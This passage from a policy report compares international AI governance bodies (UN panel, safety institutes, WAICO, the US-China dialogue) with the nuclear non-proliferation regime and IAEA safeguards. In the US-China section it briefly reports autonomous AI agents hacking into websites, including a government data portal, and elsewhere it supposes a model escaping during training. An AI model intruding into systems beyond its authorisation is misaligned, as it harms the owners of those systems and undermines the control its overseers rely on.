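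The main strength of the two bodies is that almost every country belongs to the UN, including those that will never build a frontier model but could be harmed by one. A shared account of the evidence could also help governments agree on common tests, since they cannot agree on how to recognise a dangerous model if they disagree about what models can do. But the resolution restricts both bodies to the non-military domain, and neither can make rules or require a company to hand over data. The panel has to work from what laboratories publish or choose to share, so it will usually know less about the newest systems than the people who built them.

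National institutes do the testing. Britain founded one of the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both belong to a network that the United States launched in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

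The network suits the coordination problem well because its members compare methods and try out joint tests, which is easier in a small group than across the whole UN. Guey and colleagues give the network a breadth of 0.25, the lowest of their fifteen cases, and China's absence is the biggest gap in its membership. A common method written without China may do little to reassure either side about Chinese models.

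Access is a harder problem. An institute needs a model before release if its findings are to change anything, and the network itself cannot compel a laboratory to provide one. The laboratory's home government can also block access. The United States stopped its laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only in October 2026. Britain is a close ally, a founding member of the network and home to one of its most capable testing bodies, so a less favoured country has little reason to rely on American models being open to foreign testers.

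The network's members are formally equals who share methods, but in practice the state that hosts most of the leading laboratories decides what the others can examine.

### Rules for companies and governments

The G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, companies should test models before and after release, report incidents, and protect model weights with physical and digital security. The code therefore addresses two aims of cooperation, preventing misuse and preventing theft. Companies can describe what they do through a reporting scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but nobody inspects them. The code sets no penalty for protecting weights badly, though a company that does so might harm its reputation.

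The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation older and larger than the European Union, has gone further with a binding treaty, which it opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe may join. The text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), obliges governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, provide remedies and report to a conference of the parties. They must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

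The convention's exemptions matter more for security than its duties do. It does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also generally exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that escapes during training or is stolen before release may therefore do its damage at the stage the treaty covers least. These exemptions were deliberate, because the negotiators wanted a treaty about rights and states seldom give a human rights body authority over their defence ministries.

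The G7's non-binding code covers the security of models. The Council of Europe treaty binds its parties but was not written for that purpose. The two texts hardly conflict, but even together they create no binding rule on model security, which a central agency would be expected to check. The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, though only for the EU market.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

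China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote both cooperation and governance. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 signatories.

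Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement* (2026) records that China's legislature ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it. Klerk.ru's *Russia Has Become a Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November.

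WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists three priorities for the organisation in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: helping developing countries build their AI capacity; matching those who need AI technology with those who can supply it, and encouraging members to build open-source ecosystems together; and supporting the UN's work. President Xi Jinping separately promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

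None of these priorities covers inspection, the testing of frontier models or protection against theft. The agreement does refer to mitigating risks and promoting safe and secure AI, and the Council may set up working groups, so a security role could come later. For now, WAICO looks more like a development agency. Its support for open-source projects could even work against security. A large part of these projects' appeal is that poorer countries can run and adapt the technology without a foreign company's permission. But if the projects come to include open-weight models with dangerous abilities, no one could recall those models after their release.

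### Testing the predictions

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing, and made three predictions so that others could check their reading. They expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and they expected no political or values-based condition for joining. They also expected little overlap in membership with the Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen founding members launched in 2020 to promote AI consistent with human rights and shared democratic values. The OECD now hosts the partnership.

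SESEC's list of the first 37 signatories supports the first prediction. Sixteen are in Asia, where SESEC counts Russia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29, and none was among the eight that followed. Most signatories are developing countries with modest AI industries. No OECD member has signed, whereas a random selection of 37 of the UN's 193 members would include about seven.

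The second prediction also seems right. SESEC says any state can join, and the published principles include respect for sovereignty and "civilizational diversity" but don't require a particular form of government.

On the third, the overlap with the Global Partnership is small: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. (Malaysia has signed the WAICO agreement and is among the partnership's invited countries.) This is only weak evidence that states are sorting themselves into camps, because the partnership has just 28 member countries apart from the EU, and a random draw would put about five of them in WAICO. The complete absence of OECD members from WAICO is much stronger evidence, although Guey and colleagues did not choose it as their test.

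The predictions were also not especially risky, because reports about the regional spread of the states China had invited were already circulating. Guey and colleagues based their expectations on these reports because there was no official roster. Dependence on China would also explain nearly the same list, since countries that borrow from it, trade heavily with it or rely on its diplomatic support might sign almost any agreement Beijing proposed. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure. The membership list alone cannot show whether a state wants an AI organisation without a values test or wants to please China.

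The second pole that Guey and colleagues describe has one very large member and many small ones. India, Mexico, Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not among the 37, so a body meant to represent the developing world still lacks several of its largest countries. India already has a seat in the Global Partnership.

One of their scores is already out of date. They gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for organisation, the joint lowest in their sample, because it had little beyond a name, a host city and a purpose. The agreement provides for a charter, a defined membership and a secretariat. That would raise the score to about 3, level with the institute network and the G7 process, though in August the founders were still settling the leadership. Because the score measures formal structure, an organisation with a secretariat and no tested decisions gets the same point for it as one with decades of practice.

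### Is WAICO a rival?

Guey and colleagues consider three readings of WAICO. It could be a case of competitive regime creation, a complement to the UN, or a way for developing countries to coordinate their position before they negotiate elsewhere. They think the third reading fits best, and see WAICO more as a caucus with a headquarters than as a rival source of rules.

The case for rivalry rests partly on what Xi said in Shanghai. The day after the signing, he warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, which The Business Times takes as a rebuke to American policy. He also criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *China Wants to Dictate the Rules of Artificial Intelligence*. If WAICO is meant to contest a rule, export controls are a more likely target than the work of the testing institutes. Washington defends those controls on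 security grounds, while China and many of WAICO's members see them as a way of keeping others behind. The two sides therefore hold opposing norms on export controls, which is the mark of conflictive fragmentation.

China has, however, taken care not to present WAICO as a replacement for the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. China also made support for the UN one of three priorities, which suggests that it does not want to draw authority away from the UN. But such support is easy to promise, especially when most UN members are developing countries whose votes China hopes to win. According to a summary in China Economic Review, the Chinese business magazine Caixin described WAICO as a push to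 shape governance outside the UN system.

Several states have joined more than one group. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the institute network that the United States launched. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened and joined WAICO less than two years later. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership. Russia works through the UN dialogue and BRICS as well as WAICO, according to Klerk.ru. Governments like these have not yet had to choose between two poles. Joining several bodies is easy because each requires little of its members.

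That could change if the commitments became more demanding. If WAICO adopted a safety certificate for AI systems and Western markets did not accept it, a Kenyan regulator would have to decide whose tests to apply. Pratt's forum-shopping model suggests that the danger would arise if buyers treated competing certificates as equal although one was much easier to get. No competing certificates exist yet. WAICO and the Western bodies compete for members, attention and the right to speak for the Global South, but they seldom write conflicting rules because they have written few binding ones.

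### Evidence of convergence

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study at Cambridge University's Bennett School that analysed 1,041 policy documents from a decade of work by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20. The study found that these forums had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and security cooperation. Turbov and his colleagues had expected competition between the United States and China to split the forums.

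Turbov's main example is transparency. APEC's economies rely on human officials who authorise the use of AI in decisions. ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense within local culture, and the G20 relies on common principles that countries can apply differently. He argues that all four approaches protect people's ability to examine, contest and correct decisions. He calls this functional equivalence and thinks governments should compare results instead of demanding that partners copy their rules.

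Convergence of this kind does not need a comprehensive agreement, so it can survive a dispute between two governments. The OECD's AI principles show how it may spread. The OECD adopted them as non-binding principles in 2019, and by 2024 they had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cited. The G20 had in effect accepted the OECD's work, which is close to what Pratt means by deference.

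But the essay gives few details of how the researchers coded the documents or how similar two priorities had to be to count as convergent. Agreement on broad aims is also the easiest kind to find. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Anna Jobin and others of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, which found that apparent agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Turbov himself says that the forums disagree on mechanisms.

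This also explains how Turbov can find convergence where Guey and colleagues find two poles, even though both samples include the OECD, ASEAN, the African Union and the UN. A topic can appear on every forum's list while ranking first on one and last on another. The two results are compatible because Turbov looks for shared topics, while the orientation index measures how forums rank them.

Most of the difficulty in AI security lies in the mechanisms. Suppose ten countries agree to guard the weights of dangerous models. One relies on hardened data centres, another on vetting staff and a third on asking companies for a yearly statement. Each can claim to serve the same function, but a thief needs to defeat only the weakest. A poor transparency mechanism mainly harms the people it was supposed to protect, whereas a poor mechanism for guarding weights harms everyone. Somebody therefore has to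 check whether the mechanisms really are equivalent, which requires a kind of access that none of these forums has.

Turbov also argues that in a distributed system, when friction blocks one path, others stay open. The American block on early access for Britain's institute does not fit this claim well. The UN, ASEAN and the G20 could still meet, but none of them could give British testers access to unreleased American models. Having many institutions protects against the failure of one only if another can do the same job. His argument is stronger where the danger is dispersed. Capable AI systems already run on consumer hardware, and attackers who use them may need little infrastructure. Police forces, cyber-defence agencies and regional bodies will have to deal with many of those attacks whatever agreements the great powers sign.

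These bodies divide some of the work. UN experts assess the evidence, the institutes test models, the G7 addresses companies, and WAICO plans to train people in poorer countries. Nobody negotiated this arrangement, and it has no procedure for passing a problem from one body to another. If an institute found that a model could help build a biological weapon, no rule would oblige it to tell the UN panel, and the panel could only describe the finding in its next report. The bodies' mandates also leave some work uncovered, above all restraint between the two leading AI powers.

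### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took up that last problem after a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both governments' accounts, reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names has no obvious effect on the substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

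Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in early November, in remarks quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

That second task overlaps with the work of the institute network, which China does not belong to. The overlap could be useful, because if American and Chinese officials agreed on similar tests for dangerous abilities, the United States could introduce them to the network and China could introduce them to WAICO. But the officials might also agree on looser tests than the network's other members would like, and those members would have no vote in the decision.

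The first argument for the channel is that it could help the United States and China tell an AI accident from an attack. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would have happened if such agents had entered sensitive American or Chinese systems. Neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A quick warning could stop the victim from retaliating for an accident.

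However, a warning is useful only if the other side trusts it. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side would have no way to check. A government embarrassed by a genuine accident might say nothing. The channel would still help when both sides want to avoid escalation and lack only information, which is a coordination problem. It would help much less in an arms race, where each side has a reason to mislead the other.

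Trump and Xi were due to take the plan further at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, the investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times, was still asking whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. An incident might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve talks. He also thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

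## How does the nuclear regime work, and where has it failed?

The nuclear regime consists mainly of the IAEA, which can inspect and report but cannot force a state to comply, and a treaty that limits who may have nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger body. It would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused, and governments did not set up the weaker IAEA until 1957.

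### The Baruch Plan

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations, or to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium, the alternative, forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically. Enrichment and reprocessing plants both have civilian uses, so controlling nuclear weapons requires deciding who may run these plants.

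In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international body, rather than individual states, should carry out all dangerous nuclear work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group believed inspecting national industries would not be enough. Under their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a United Nations Atomic Development Authority would have owned the uranium mines and done the dangerous work, including weapons research. States could still have run power stations, using fuel that the experts wrongly thought they could make useless for bombs.

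International ownership would have made violations easy to recognise. If only the authority may enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant breaks the rules whatever its stated purpose. Under today's rules, an inspector who finds the same plant has to work out what its owner intends. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The experts put little weight on punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan relied on openness and on cooperation between Washington and Moscow.

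President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives accepted him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the experts and changed their plan, leaving mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different plan.

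| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Gromyko Plan, 1946 | IAEA, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them but promise not to make weapons | States keep them and may accept inspection |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | Their owners destroy them within three months | Outside the agency's control |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, possibly including attack | Each state punishes violators under its own law | The agency can withdraw its help and report to the Security Council |
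| Veto | None on atomic matters | Remains | None in the agency, but remains in the Security Council |

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. One was the order of its steps, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities and ended with the United States giving up its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its raw materials, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. If the process had stopped halfway, the United States would still have had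 its bombs, along with a good idea of where to find the Soviet programme.

Openness was also dangerous for the Soviet Union, because any monitoring thorough enough to convince Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb would have shown American planners what to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Some American generals did favour a preventive strike in those years, so the Soviet fear of attack had some basis.

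Baruch's critics thought he was wrong to concentrate on the veto. Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war, and a veto in the UN Security Council would not stop them. His argument is convincing when the violator is one of the two superpowers. It is less convincing when the violator is a smaller state friendly with a permanent member of the Council, because that member can veto sanctions.

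Neither side wanted an agreement badly enough to overcome these obstacles. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko was still certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

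Better drafting would therefore probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept a junior role or if the two sides' forces had been roughly equal. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### Why governments accepted the IAEA

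President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The agency would share civilian nuclear technology and guard against its military use. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower was also trying to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from weapons and shape the new world order.

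The agency opened in 1957 with a much smaller task than Baruch had proposed for his authority. It left bombs with the states that had them, and mines and plants with their national owners. At first it inspected only what it had helped to supply or what states volunteered. In return, countries without nuclear expertise could get training and technical help. The superpowers gave up almost nothing, and most inspections would take place in other countries.

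Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. She also doubts the familiar story that Hiroshima convinced leaders they had to stop the spread of the bomb, since several of those involved thought they couldn't. On her account, the IAEA is a compromise among governments that wanted different things, and anyone studying its design should ask what each of them got.

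Timing also mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed likely to lock in American dominance. By 1957, the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly.

The offer of help made the agency popular. It had 179 members by November 2024, according to its head, Rafael Grossi, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. But civilian help could also bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

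### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Inspection became a general duty only with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, keep their weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.

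In exchange, the states without weapons may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers have promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The states without weapons also benefit from one another's restraint. A country that fears its neighbour's bomb may want its own, but can do without one if it is confident that the neighbour has none. States therefore need assurance that others are keeping to the treaty, which the inspectors help to provide.

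Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. This explains why the two rivals cooperated on the treaty, but not why more than 180 other countries accepted an inferior status. Some had no prospect of building a bomb, while others had a superpower to protect them or wanted reactors.

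The bargain remains contentious. The treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology but does not say whether this includes enrichment. Iran says it does, and American governments have often disagreed. Röhrlich notes that most proliferation crises have involved opposing views of where peaceful use ends. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not break it by building weapons. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

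### Safeguards step by step

A state under full safeguards first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. The agency and the state then divide those plants into "material balance areas", where everything that goes in or out can be measured. The operator keeps accounts for each area, and periodically takes stock and sends the agency an itemised list. The list gives the type, quantity, location and physical form of the material (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

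Inspectors compare the lists with the operator's records. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Measuring everything again at every visit would take too long, so they seal containers they have already checked and leave cameras running between visits. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the container. The agency calls the unbroken record from seals and cameras "continuity of knowledge", and a long gap in it can be very hard to repair.

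In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Analysts in Vienna compare the inspectors' findings with each state's declarations and with outside information such as news reports and scientific papers. Krawec regards this comparison as the system's main strength, because a state trying to deceive the agency has to make all the sources agree. The agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

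If the evidence doesn't fit, the agency asks the state to explain. If the answers remain unsatisfactory, the Director General reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. It can also report the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The IAEA itself does not punish violators, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses, so enforcement often depends on what the most powerful states want.

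Inspectors also have to detect diversion quickly, because turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts may take only a week or so. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of these materials within about a month if they have not been in a reactor, and of uranium that still needs enrichment within about a year. Even detection within a month may come too late to prevent the first bomb, but a state also has to consider how other governments will respond once they find out.

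### What the accounts can detect

For each material balance area, the agency calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The IAEA judges the result against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making one explosive device cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The figures allow for losses during manufacture. Some critics consider them too high because a skilled designer could make a device with less.

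Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho. It starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg, enough for five bombs by the agency's standard.

The apparent loss of 40 kg could be measurement error rather than theft. Much of the plutonium is dissolved in acid or stuck in pipes and filters, which makes it difficult to measure. An error of 1 per cent of the yearly flow would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is twice the apparent loss.

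A simple statistical test shows that such accounts can miss large removals. If the 80 kg is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and the agency accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is removed, it must ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. An operator who secretly removes 8 kg over the year raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent. The operator would have to remove about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the agency had a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

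More frequent accounting makes a sudden theft easier to detect. A monthly balance covers a flow of about 667 kg, with an error of about 6.7 kg. Removing 8 kg in a single month would set off an alarm about one time in three. But if the monthly errors are independent, twelve tests a year would also produce at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years without theft. If an operator spread the theft evenly over the twelve months, the chance of at least one alarm would rise only to about 53 per cent.

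The difficulty comes from the size of the plant. At a facility that handles 100 kg a year, an error of 1 per cent is only 1 kg, and inspectors can tell from the books whether a bomb's worth is missing. Large reprocessing plants need cameras, seals and inspectors on site at all times. Few countries have such plants, so the system is more manageable than the Rokkasho figures suggest. The system also depends on a scarce physical material that can be counted. Some researchers see advanced chips as the counterpart for AI.

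### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Accounting for declared material also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit its main research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at the same centre. In 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash programme to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb before inspectors noticed, but the war interrupted it.

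The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct but had not done enough to find out whether they were complete. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections of undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a state must declare and where inspectors may go. States must declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, under the protocol. Inspectors can usually get access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and they can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

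The protocol addressed the weakness that Iraq had exposed, but it applies only to states that accept it, as more than 140 have. A government planning a secret programme has a reason to stay out, though its refusal may attract suspicion.

In North Korea, inspectors noticed the problem early. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, when it said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, and only once. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council.

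In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected a false declaration from very little evidence, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

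The treaty's withdrawal clause remains unchanged. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state that withdraws is still responsible for earlier violations, and promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay. The sanctions it has imposed since 2006 have not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea had finished the exterior of an extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

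The nuclear regime failed in Syria, first at detection and then at enforcement. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor that the IAEA had known nothing about. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, after clearing away the ruins. They found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council that June, over the opposition of Russia and China, but the Council did nothing. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, and the agency got wider access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. The case did not lead to a reform comparable to the one after Iraq.

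### Iran

Iran has been a member of the NPT throughout its dispute with the agency and denies wanting a bomb. Wasil dates its secret nuclear programme to the late 1990s and early 2000s. After Iranian informants exposed it, inspectors found violations. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work. When Iran did not comply, the Council passed a series of sanctions, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for them.

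The sanctions led to negotiations, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment, and more intrusive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The deal also prevented Iran's allies on the Security Council from using a veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that suspension.

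The United States left the deal in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The first Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspections were inadequate, which the deal's supporters denied. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Britain, France and Germany used the special procedure to bring back UN sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China did not accept that the sanctions were legally in force.

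On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at several undeclared sites. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency suspended its work and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and it has never inspected the Isfahan plant.

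Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also says the stockpile would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it, nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site, but it has not been able to check.

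Attempts to restore inspections have repeatedly broken down. Much of the chronology here comes from the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, although Grossi insisted that a state cannot suspend its safeguards duties. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November, but Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the same day the Board passed another resolution against Iran.

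A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States and Israel again attacked nuclear facilities. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and inspections seemed likely to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, but Iran still kept them out of its other facilities.

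On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China were likely to block any action. The Board had taken almost the same step in 2006, when the great powers agreed, but this time they were deeply divided.

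In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). This means that the agency lost continuity of knowledge in June 2025 and cannot say where the material is. It is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme. Six days later, at a Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

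Iran blames the US and Israeli attacks for the halt in nuclear inspections. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that before the strikes the IAEA could account for Iran's nuclear material to the last gram. In TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı*, he contrasts the agency's silence now with the roughly ten resolutions its governing bodies passed after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said at the end of November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks.

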